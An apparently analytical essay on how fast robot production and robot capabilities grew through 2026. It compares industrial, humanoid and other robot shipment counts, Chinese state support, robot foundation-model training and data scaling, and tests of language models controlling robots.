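Installations were also higher in 2025 than in the years before. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reported that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024 and more than 500,000 in each of the three previous years. Yearly installations therefore rose by at most 8 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Even with the jump in 2025, they grew by only about a fifth in four years, and at that pace they would take about 15 years to double.

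Nearly all of the jump came from China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total and 59,000 more than the year before. In the rest of the world, installations stayed at about 247,000. The United States installed almost 38,500, up 12 per cent, and overtook Japan, where installations fell by 19 per cent. Germany's fell by 8 per cent. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that car makers in China installed 38 per cent more robots than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms 44 per cent more.

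Manufacturing has room for many more robots. IFR (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea, the highest ratio of any country. If manufacturing employment stayed the same, the world would need seven times as many robots to match South Korea's ratio. That would take about 23 years at the present growth rate of 9 per cent a year, but less than three years if the stock doubled annually.

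Sales of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are growing faster than sales of industrial robots. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales in 2025 at almost 250,000. At 24 per cent growth, yearly sales would double in 3.2 years. Nearly half of these robots move goods around warehouses, hospitals and similar places. Others guide visitors or clean floors. The figures are less reliable than those for industrial robots because they come from a sample of companies, and IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

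### Humanoid robots

The humanoid robot industry is much smaller but growing far faster. TechNode reported that the market research firm Omdia expected shipments of about 13,000 humanoids for 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers produced about 16,000.

Makers shipped more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. TechNode reports that Smart Analytics Global, another market research firm, counted about 19,100, up from 5,100 in the first half of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. On either count, half-yearly shipments doubled about every six months. Denain and Rivière found the same doubling time for yearly production from 2022 to 2025.

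Growth may have slowed a little since. Counterpoint later put humanoid robot shipments at over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Shipments therefore averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year. The rise from that average to the third-quarter figure implies a doubling time of about eight months, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. A single quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, since a few large orders can move the total.

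If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000 humanoids, more than three times the 2025 figure. Cotra's round number of 10,000 a year is therefore out of date. If output doubled every year from 54,000, the total made would pass 100 million in the eleventh year, instead of the fourteenth when starting from 10,000.

A growth rate measured from such a small base is a poor guide to later years. In an extreme example, the Shenzhen company UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, an increase of 35,866 per cent, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. That means it sold three the year before. Its sales had doubled about every six weeks, and two more years at the same rate would take it to 140 million robots a year.

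A company can go from making three robots to making a thousand with one assembly line and parts its suppliers already have in stock. Going from a hundred thousand to several million requires new robot factories and probably new parts factories too. Denain and Rivière add that most buyers of humanoids so far want them for research or marketing. Demand for those uses is limited, so current sales are a poor guide to how many robots the world would buy if robots could do most manual work.

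They don't dismiss the trend altogether. Humanoids are growing faster than many other products did at a comparable stage, and their makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, because until now they have not needed them. But Denain and Rivière put more trust in their figures for other kinds of robots:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
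|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Quadrupeds are the most interesting of these for the fast view, because their output already doubles in less than a year and many of the buyers put them to practical use in inspection, security and surveillance. Low prices have helped a great deal. Chinese makers sell quadrupeds for less than a tenth of what the American firm Boston Dynamics charges, and the cheapest cost about $1,600. Output is still small, though, at 81,000 quadrupeds.

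Robotic arms are the oldest type and the slowest to grow. But age alone doesn't determine how fast production grows, since production of arms took off again in the 2010s, after a long plateau, when China expanded its manufacturing. Drones and wheeled robots (mostly robot vacuum cleaners) show that an industry can make many millions of machines a year and still double its output in about three years. All of this growth happened with ordinary engineers in charge and robots of limited ability.

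### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 18,000. The low figure is IFR's first count of humanoids, and the high one comes from *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) by the market research firm IDC.

Much of this gap comes from how each organisation defines a humanoid. IFR counts only full-size models, taller than 140 centimetres, that their makers intend for professional use beyond research and entertainment. It also leaves out consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The height rule excludes a large part of the market, because the two best-selling lines, Unitree's G1 and the X series from the Shanghai company AgiBot, are both small. IFR does not require legs, however. IDC also includes humanoids on wheels, and AgiBot's range has full-size, half-size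 and wheeled models, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026).

The sources also count robots at different stages. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counts robots that customers have installed, while Omdia counts robots that makers have shipped. Counterpoint's figure is about 3,000 higher than Omdia's, although one would expect fewer installations than shipments in a growing market, because robots are shipped before they are installed.

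Tesla accounts for part of the difference. Counterpoint gives it nearly 5 per cent of the 2025 market, or almost 800 robots, while Omdia gives it 1 per cent, or about 130. If Tesla built most of its Optimus humanoids for its own factories, it could have installed hundreds that it never shipped to a customer. The remaining difference of about 2,000 robots must have another cause. Omdia's numbers have also changed. It first put Unitree at 4,200 robots for the year, but *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites Omdia for more than 5,000.

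Three firms have published enough detail on the first half of 2026 to show where their figures differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's figures.

| Counting firm | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,500 |
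| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint rank the same five companies in the same order, and Forbes noticed that both give Unitree a 31 per cent share. Smart Analytics Global's counts are lower for all five companies, by 13 per cent for AgiBot and 16 per cent for Unitree. A difference in when the two firms count a robot would affect every company about equally, whereas a disagreement over whether to count wheeled robots would affect some much more than others. When shipments double every six months, a firm that counts each robot six weeks later will report about 15 per cent fewer. Timing is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, though not the only one.

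IDC's total is higher because it counts about twice as many robots from the smaller makers as the other two firms do, although it counts fewer from Unitree. It has probably found more of the smaller companies or classed more of their products as humanoids.

Chinese industry bodies have published much higher numbers. An alliance of Chinese humanoid companies says the country's makers shipped over 30,000 robots in the same six months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). A report presented at the World Robot Conference in Beijing gave a figure above 40,000, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes*. Counterpoint attributes about 19,000 robots to the five largest makers, all of them Chinese, and about 3,000 to everyone else. For 40,000 to be right, the smaller companies must have shipped at least six times as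 many as Counterpoint found, unless its count for the five largest is also far too low. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and some sell very cheap models that other analysts may class as toys, but organisations that promote an industry also have a reason to report high numbers.

These disagreements affect the totals more than the growth rate. The three research firms' figures for the first half of 2025 are all between 4,700 and 5,600, and their doubling times range from about five months to a little over six. One firm's series is therefore a better measure of growth in humanoids than a mix of sources. Comparing Omdia's total for 2025 with the Beijing report's for early 2026, for example, would show growth that came partly from a change of definition.

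### What buyers do with humanoids

The research firms disagree most about what the robots are used for. Smart Analytics Global found that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Data production means using robots to record movements that later robots will learn from. Counterpoint puts service and guidance at about 19 per cent, manufacturing at 13 per cent, and warehousing and logistics at 5 per cent.

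If "industrial and commercial" means work in factories, warehouses and shops, the two findings contradict each other, because Counterpoint's shares for such work add up to only 37 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would require counting more than half of Counterpoint's entertainment, data and research robots as commercial.

That is possible if Smart Analytics Global sorts robots by who pays for them and Counterpoint by what they do. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots as performers. A rental company is a commercial customer even if its robots are used only for entertainment, and so is a technology firm that buys fifty humanoids to collect training data. The other 30 per cent would then go mainly to universities, schools and private buyers. This roughly fits Unitree's 31 per cent market share, since research and education is its strongest segment, though some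 of its robots must go to other segments.

On that reading both firms could be right, but the 70 per cent figure would be a poor measure of how much useful work humanoids do. Counterpoint's breakdown is the better guide, and IDC's is close to it. Koetsier reports that IDC found about 69 per cent of humanoids went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for their AI models. Car makers, among the first industrial customers, were trying out "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

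Humanoid shipments for practical uses are also growing. IDC's 69 per cent was down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier, so the share for everything else rose from about 16 to 31 per cent while total shipments grew more than fivefold. If both percentages refer to the first half of the year, shipments for practical uses rose about tenfold, from fewer than 800 robots to about 7,700.

But the numbers are still tiny by industrial standards. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing and logistics come to about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories installed an average of about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots per half-year in 2025. A shipment to a factory also doesn't prove that the robot does enough work to justify its cost.

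### Targets and deliveries

Company targets have been a poor guide to output in the United States. In March 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's employees that the company hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Counterpoint counted fewer than 800 installed, and Omdia counted about 130 shipped. Figure, a Californian start-up, announced in the same month a production line that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Omdia put Figure's share at 2 per cent in 2025, or about 260 robots. Agility Robotics built its RoboFab factory in Oregon with a stated target of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500.

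The figures for 2026 don't suggest that the American companies have caught up. Tesla planned to begin mass production of its third-generation Optimus during the year, but it is not among Counterpoint's five largest makers for either the first half or the third quarter. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese companies had more than 97 per cent of shipments in the first half, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for all other makers combined. IDC's estimate of 95 per cent would leave about 1,250. Either count might miss robots that Tesla kept for its own use.

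UBTECH has done much better against its target. It planned to ship 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S industrial humanoids in 2026 and later raised this to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, but ПРАЙМ gives it 19.8 per cent of Counterpoint's total for the third quarter, or about 3,200 robots. That makes roughly 4,200 in nine months, so UBTECH will probably reach 5,000 humanoids of all kinds by the end of the year, and perhaps 5,000 Walkers. Its growth also accounts for more than half of the rise in the world total from the average quarter of the first half to the third quarter. AgiBot's third-quarter share comes to about 4,600 robots, slightly below its average for the previous two quarters.

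AgiBot says it had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,400. This close match is only limited confirmation, because research firms often depend on manufacturers for their numbers, and AgiBot cites Counterpoint for its own market share. AgiBot's revenue provides a partial check. The company reported nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion for all of 2025. It aims for more than 10 billion yuan by 2027, which would require sales at about two and a half times the first-half pace.

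Unitree, which is listed in Shanghai, reported revenue of 1.82 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, 56 per cent more than a year earlier, and net profit of 387 million yuan. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that it shipped over 11,000 humanoids in that time, more than twice its total for all of 2025. Revenue grew far more slowly than the number of humanoids, probably in part because prices fell, though Unitree's revenue also includes robot dogs. IDC's average price for a humanoid fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. A count of robots gives a cheap entertainment robot the same weight as a factory machine that costs many times more, so the count can rise much faster than the value of what the industry makes.

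Some companies announce capacity instead of sales. Matrix Robotics, a start-up in Shanghai, told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 humanoids in 2026 if it had the orders. By June it had about 1,000 orders and had made a few hundred robots. Such capacity would be useful if demand suddenly rose, but until then nobody can tell how much of it exists.

### The part played by the Chinese state

A rise in robot production is weaker evidence that AI could expand physical industry quickly if something other than better AI causes it, and in China government policy is one cause. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success with industrial robots to a national strategy that began ten years ago. The latest five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth.

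Beijing has told local governments to give humanoid start-ups land and office space, and has ordered banks to lend to them on favourable terms, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. The state is also a large customer. Chinese makers received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, and Chan reports that Morgan Stanley found many came from state-owned enterprises, which wanted humanoids for power plants, data centres and entertainment. At the bank's average price of $46,000, the orders would buy about 6,400 robots, roughly half of Omdia's world total for the year.

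Sales figures don't show whether a state-owned power company buys humanoids because they do a job well or because the government wants the industry to grow. In 2025 the government itself warned publicly of a bubble in humanoid robots. China then had more than 140 makers offering over 330 models, few of which had proved commercially useful. Chibo Tang, of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners, told Chan that uses were still so limited that companies could not really go into mass production.

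Government purchases cannot explain all the growth, however. By IDC's count, Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Customers elsewhere bought about 5,500, at least as many as the whole world, China included, had bought in the same months of 2025. These foreign customers benefit from prices that Chinese subsidies help to keep low, but no Chinese official told them to buy. Forecasters who follow the industry closely have also underestimated its growth. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected 14,000 humanoid shipments in China for the year, and it later raised its forecast to 28,000 and then to 50,000. Shipments in China had passed 19,000 by the end of June, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

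Production that governments pay for is weak evidence that AI has made robots useful, but it is better evidence of how quickly manufacturers can respond to demand, which the fast view also depends on. AgiBot was founded in February 2023 and had built 20,000 humanoids three and a half years later.

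## What robots can learn to do

In 2026 most new humanoids still went to entertainers, researchers and companies collecting data, and software is a large part of the reason. An ordinary industrial robot repeats movements an engineer programmed in advance, so every part has to arrive in the same place. To handle an untidy shelf, a robot has to choose its movements from what its cameras show. Companies now develop software for this much as they develop chatbots. They train a large neural network, called a robot foundation model, on broad data and then adapt it to control robots in particular tasks.

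### How companies train a robot

Training usually starts with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to connect pictures with words. It can recognise a teapot before anyone shows a robot how to lift one. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Physical Intelligence built on a Google model of this kind with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

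The company then needs recordings of robots at work. These typically come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Each recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's commands.

Engineers next attach a smaller network that outputs movements, and train the model to predict what the operator did. Training maximises the average, over all the recordings, of

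log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the operator's next short series of actions, o is what the robot's sensors have just recorded, and C is the instruction, such as "peel vegetables". π(a | o, C) is the probability the model assigns to those actions. π0.7 predicts 50 actions at once, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these, and the model then predicts again from new images.

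For the best results on one task, companies usually fine-tune the model by training it further on demonstrations of that task. An operator typically repeats the task hundreds of times, the roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

The last step is practice through reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence introduced a method for this in November 2025 and used it to train specialist models that made espresso, folded laundry or built boxes. To train π0.7, a single general model, the company added the specialists' practice runs, including failures, to the training data. People scored runs from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, so that the model could learn from a bad run without copying it. In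 use, the prompt always specifies top quality and no mistakes. π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists on all of their tasks, and it was faster at building boxes and folding difficult laundry.

### Finding enough data

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the million or so episodes (recordings of one attempt at a task) in the largest robot datasets. The units are very different, but if an episode lasted a minute on average, a million would total only about 17,000 hours, which eight people working full time could record in a year. The text used to train chatbots was already on the internet, but hardly anyone had a reason to record how hands move and how hard they press.

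Simulation is cheaper and safer than recording real robots. But simulators often fail to reproduce how unpredictably real objects behave, and engineers need a lot of real data to calibrate them. Video of people can also substitute for robot recordings, though human hands move differently from grippers. π0.7 learned partly from video that people filmed from their own point of view. It also uses a separate image generator, trained on web data, to produce an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the robot then tries to match.

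The start-up Generalist has gone furthest in replacing robot data with recordings of people. It gave people cheap wearable devices that record what their hands do, and by April 2026 it had over half a million hours of recordings. It trained the base version of its GEN-1 model on these without any robot data. A thousand people working full time could record that many hours in about three months, so the shortage of data looks more like a matter of money than a fixed limit.

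Robots already in use also supply training data. When Physical Intelligence added data from the robot maker Weave to its training, Weave's robots missed 42 per cent fewer grasps and needed half as many human interventions. A similar loop of using robots, collecting data and retraining took decades for self-driving cars. Wearable devices avoid part of that delay because people can use them to record a job before any robot is good enough to attempt it.

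### What robots could do in early 2026

The best baseline is from Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks, counting only robots that act without human control. They used five levels:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
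- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of what the task requires, with reasonable reliability, in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task for real in a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do it commercially, with proven economic value.

| Task | Level in February 2026 | Best results | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable | Close to human or faster |
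| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | About 4 times slower |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 to 10 times slower for most robots |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job only | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% for rigid plugs within easy reach; no attempt inside a case | 27 seconds per plug |
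| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks and a person does the screwing | No measurement |

The warehouse robots succeed partly because their owners can arrange the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows thousands of kinds of items, from books to bags of sweets, in an area closed to people, and signals for help with the few it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to move the robot into position first.

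Among the companies working on laundry, DYNA Robotics had the strongest evidence of sustained work. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human help, reportedly at about 60 per cent of human speed. At that rate, a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the folds were elaborate. At a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99 per cent passed a quality check. However, towels and napkins are more uniform than a household's clothes.

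Rivière and Denain conclude that poor transfer limits robots more than low speed does. Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from the training data. Most robot demos don't test it. For example, a Physical Intelligence robot turned a key in a lock, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that particular lock. Google DeepMind needed 2,000 training demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe under easy conditions, and the robot still failed 30 per cent of the time.

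Working 20 hours a day can only partly make up for a robot's low speed. A robot four times slower than a person would do five hours' worth of human work in that time. To match a person working eight hours, it could be at most 2.5 times slower. A firm can also make up for low speed by buying more robots, but that doesn't help when a robot fails with unfamiliar objects, because every copy will fail in the same way.

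If robots' skills don't transfer to new conditions, that would limit construction more than manufacturing during an industrial explosion. New factories could keep conditions constant, as warehouses do, but building sites change every day. Construction makes up nearly a fifth of output in Binder's automated economy.

### Results from the rest of 2026

Robots have quickly become more reliable at the tasks they are trained on. In April, Generalist reported that GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64 per cent for its GEN-0 model five months earlier and 19 per cent for a model without pretraining. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task and folded a box in 12 seconds, nearly three times faster than earlier models.

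These averages match the results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist also published long runs without human intervention, including over 1,800 packed blocks, 200 folded boxes and 100 packed phones. The run of 100 is limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. The run of 1,800 blocks makes a failure rate much above 0.2 per cent unlikely, unless the company picked the best of many runs. The company says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

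Robots have also improved at transferring what they learn to unfamiliar settings and tasks, from a lower starting point. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each, it followed far more instructions than the company's earlier models. Across their experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

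One of these combinations was folding T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model's training data included shirt folding only by other robots, most of them much lighter. The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also done the task only with other robots, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time on their first attempts. If skills generally transfer between robots in this way, companies could collect data on cheap, light robots and use the skills on industrial ones.

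Longer unfamiliar tasks are harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot that was simply told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used records of this coaching to train the part of the system that issues instructions, and the robot could do the task without a coach. Nobody had to demonstrate any movements. It is unclear how new the task was, because after a long search the company found two recordings of robots closing air fryers in its own training data and some related material in a public dataset.

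Results from customers' sites are less controlled but more realistic. Physical Intelligence reported in February that one of its models, running on a robot from the company Ultra, had packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If this figure refers to time, people had to take over for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a single model that controls a humanoid's whole body as it walks, crouches and uses both hands. It removed a light bulb with a 92 per cent success rate, according to 观点网's *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2 实现全身控制拆灯泡成功率92%* (2026). But Constantin (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lags behind. In November, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it designed to be more dexterous, more reliable and faster to learn, according to InfoQ's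 *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026).

Scores on broad tests remain low. *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (环球网, 2026) reports that in December the Chinese company Manifold AI took first place on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, ahead of NVIDIA, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, with a success rate of only 36 per cent. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks. These figures are consistent with Generalist's 99 per cent, because a company can now make a robot very reliable at a simple task it has chosen and trained for, while no model is reliable across a wide range of tasks.

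Some of Epoch's February findings are already out of date. Rivière and Denain found that foundation models still needed fine-tuning to perform their best on hard tasks, but π0.7 has since matched fine-tuned models without fine-tuning. They found no robot that had taken a rubbish bag out of an indoor bin, and very little use of kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. π0.7 can replace a bin bag and make espresso, and with coaching it can use a toaster.

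Their "validated in lab" grade for parcels also looks too low now, if packing orders for Ultra's customers is similar enough to sorting parcels on a conveyor. Cooking is probably still at the early research stage, although coaching may be a way to teach robots new recipes. None of these results comes close to assembling flat-pack furniture or connecting cables inside a PC, so those grades still seem right.

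Most customers still have to train a robot for each job. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The developers collect demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it on their robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. The robot maker Almond took four days to teach its Axol robot to smooth the edges of spacers that are used to build Axol robots. Another customer, Actor, uses the models in a wheel loader that runs with nobody in its cab and fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah.

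Four days is quick, and every other Axol could then use the same model. But an economy has an enormous number of jobs like smoothing spacers, and people currently have to choose, demonstrate and check each one.

### How small failure rates add up

If a robot completes each of a job's n steps with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the robot finishes the job with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
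|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | near 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula underestimates how often a robot will succeed if it can notice and correct its mistakes. GEN-1 can do this to some extent. When a washer slips in its grip, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. If a robot got 99 per cent of steps right at the first attempt and corrected nine-tenths of its errors, its effective success rate would be 99.9 per cent per step.

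Improvements of this kind can take a long time. In Cotra and Lee, Lee pointed out that Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Holson says Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

METR measures AI progress in software by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has been doubling every few months. A rough equivalent for robots is the number of steps a robot has an even chance of completing without a failure. If the robot fails a small fraction q of its steps, that number is about 0.69 ÷ q. Counting each attempt at one of Generalist's three tasks as a step, GEN-0 had an even chance of completing one or two in a row, and GEN-1 about 69.

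That would be a far steeper rise than METR's, but it covers two models and three tasks that the developer chose. Measuring the trend properly would require testing every new model on the same wide range of unfamiliar tasks and timing skilled people on them. Such tests are expensive because, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains, a language model can answer thousands of questions by itself, while a robot needs either large-scale simulation or real hardware, with someone resetting the scene after each attempt.

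It Can Think recommends comparing models in pairs because this requires relatively few tests. On a service called RoboArena, volunteers judge two models against each other, and the results are converted into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings show which model is better, but not how much useful work either could do. The method is also open to abuse. It Can Think reports that some teams volunteered as judges but often did not complete their assigned evaluations.

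Another way to measure progress is to compare it with earlier forecasts. In September 2025 Holson published 15 "Humanoid Olympic" challenges, such as opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15, according to Scientific American. But the robots' success rate averaged only about 52 per cent, according to Rivière and Denain, and the company had collected up to nine hours of task-specific data for most of the challenges.

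### Does more data bring steady progress?

Language models improve predictably as they grow. Their error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims the same for robots. If this is right, companies can invest in more data with some confidence about how much it will improve their robots.

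But a scaling law can also imply that high reliability requires far more data. If failures fall as D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Holson's impression is that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times more data. If each such step halved the failure rate on unfamiliar tasks, α would be about 0.3, and going from 20 per cent failures to 1 per cent would take about 20,000 times as much data. A developer starting with half a million hours of data would then need 10 billion hours. A fleet of 1.4 million robots working 20 hours a day could record that much in a year, although much of it would be repetitive.

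Generalist's results improved much faster than Holson's pace. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, failures on the three tasks fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent, which at his pace would have needed more than 100,000 times as much data. The company credits better training methods and reinforcement learning as well as more data. But Generalist tested the model on tasks it had fine-tuned it for, while Holson was talking about unfamiliar conditions, where progress may well be slower.

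The kind of data also matters. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of π0.7 on different amounts of laundry data, from the best 30 per cent of recordings to all of them. The model kept improving as they added worse recordings if the data was labelled for speed and quality, but without the labels, extra data could make it worse. In another experiment, removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks substantially more than removing a random fifth. Half a million more hours of folding boxes would therefore probably improve performance on new tasks less than a smaller amount of more varied work.

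### General language models as robot controllers

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work includes tasks that require real-time control and spatial reasoning. Anthropic has tested how well its Claude models, which it did not design for robotics, can currently operate robots.

In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone (*Project Fetch*, 2026). A researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved Claude's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude alone took under 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with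 Claude and 361 for the team without.

These tasks were mainly programming, such as connecting to the dog's camera and detecting the ball. Claude failed to fetch the ball: it got the dog behind the ball but could not push it home accurately. People had done this with a hand-held controller.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested movement more directly by having language models operate a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and several completed none. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulation while the models decided what to do, because a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models could give only one every few seconds.

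Success rates rose greatly when the language model supervised a robot foundation model, accepting or changing its proposed movements. But every language model did worse than the robot model alone, because they interfered too often. The exception was three new tasks that the robot model always failed. Several language models did better on these, and Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

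Many of the failures involved locating objects. A cursor that reported which object it was on, and how far away that object was, raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. With a real robot dog, no model could complete a lap of an office corridor, and one model ran the dog at a glass door because its target was reflected in the glass.

Stronger models have come out since, so these results understate what general AI can do at the end of 2026. They are still evidence that skill at office work doesn't automatically bring physical skill. Companies can get around this problem by dividing the work between models. In July, for example, Google DeepMind released a reasoning model that directs robots and tools, alongside the model that moves the robot's body (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

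General AI could also speed up robotics research, which would support the fast view even if chatbots never controlled robots directly. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours, a graphics processor and a simulator to train controllers for legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently produced the best controllers, and results improved across successive generations of Claude models.

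### Is the limit control or the body?

If Cotra is right that control is the main limit, better software could be enough. If the main limit is robots' hands, companies will first have to design better hands and find suppliers who can make them in large numbers.

Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck, citing what machines can do when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. The rarity of such machines doesn't show that the hardware was poor, because an employer had to pay for both the machine and its operator. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

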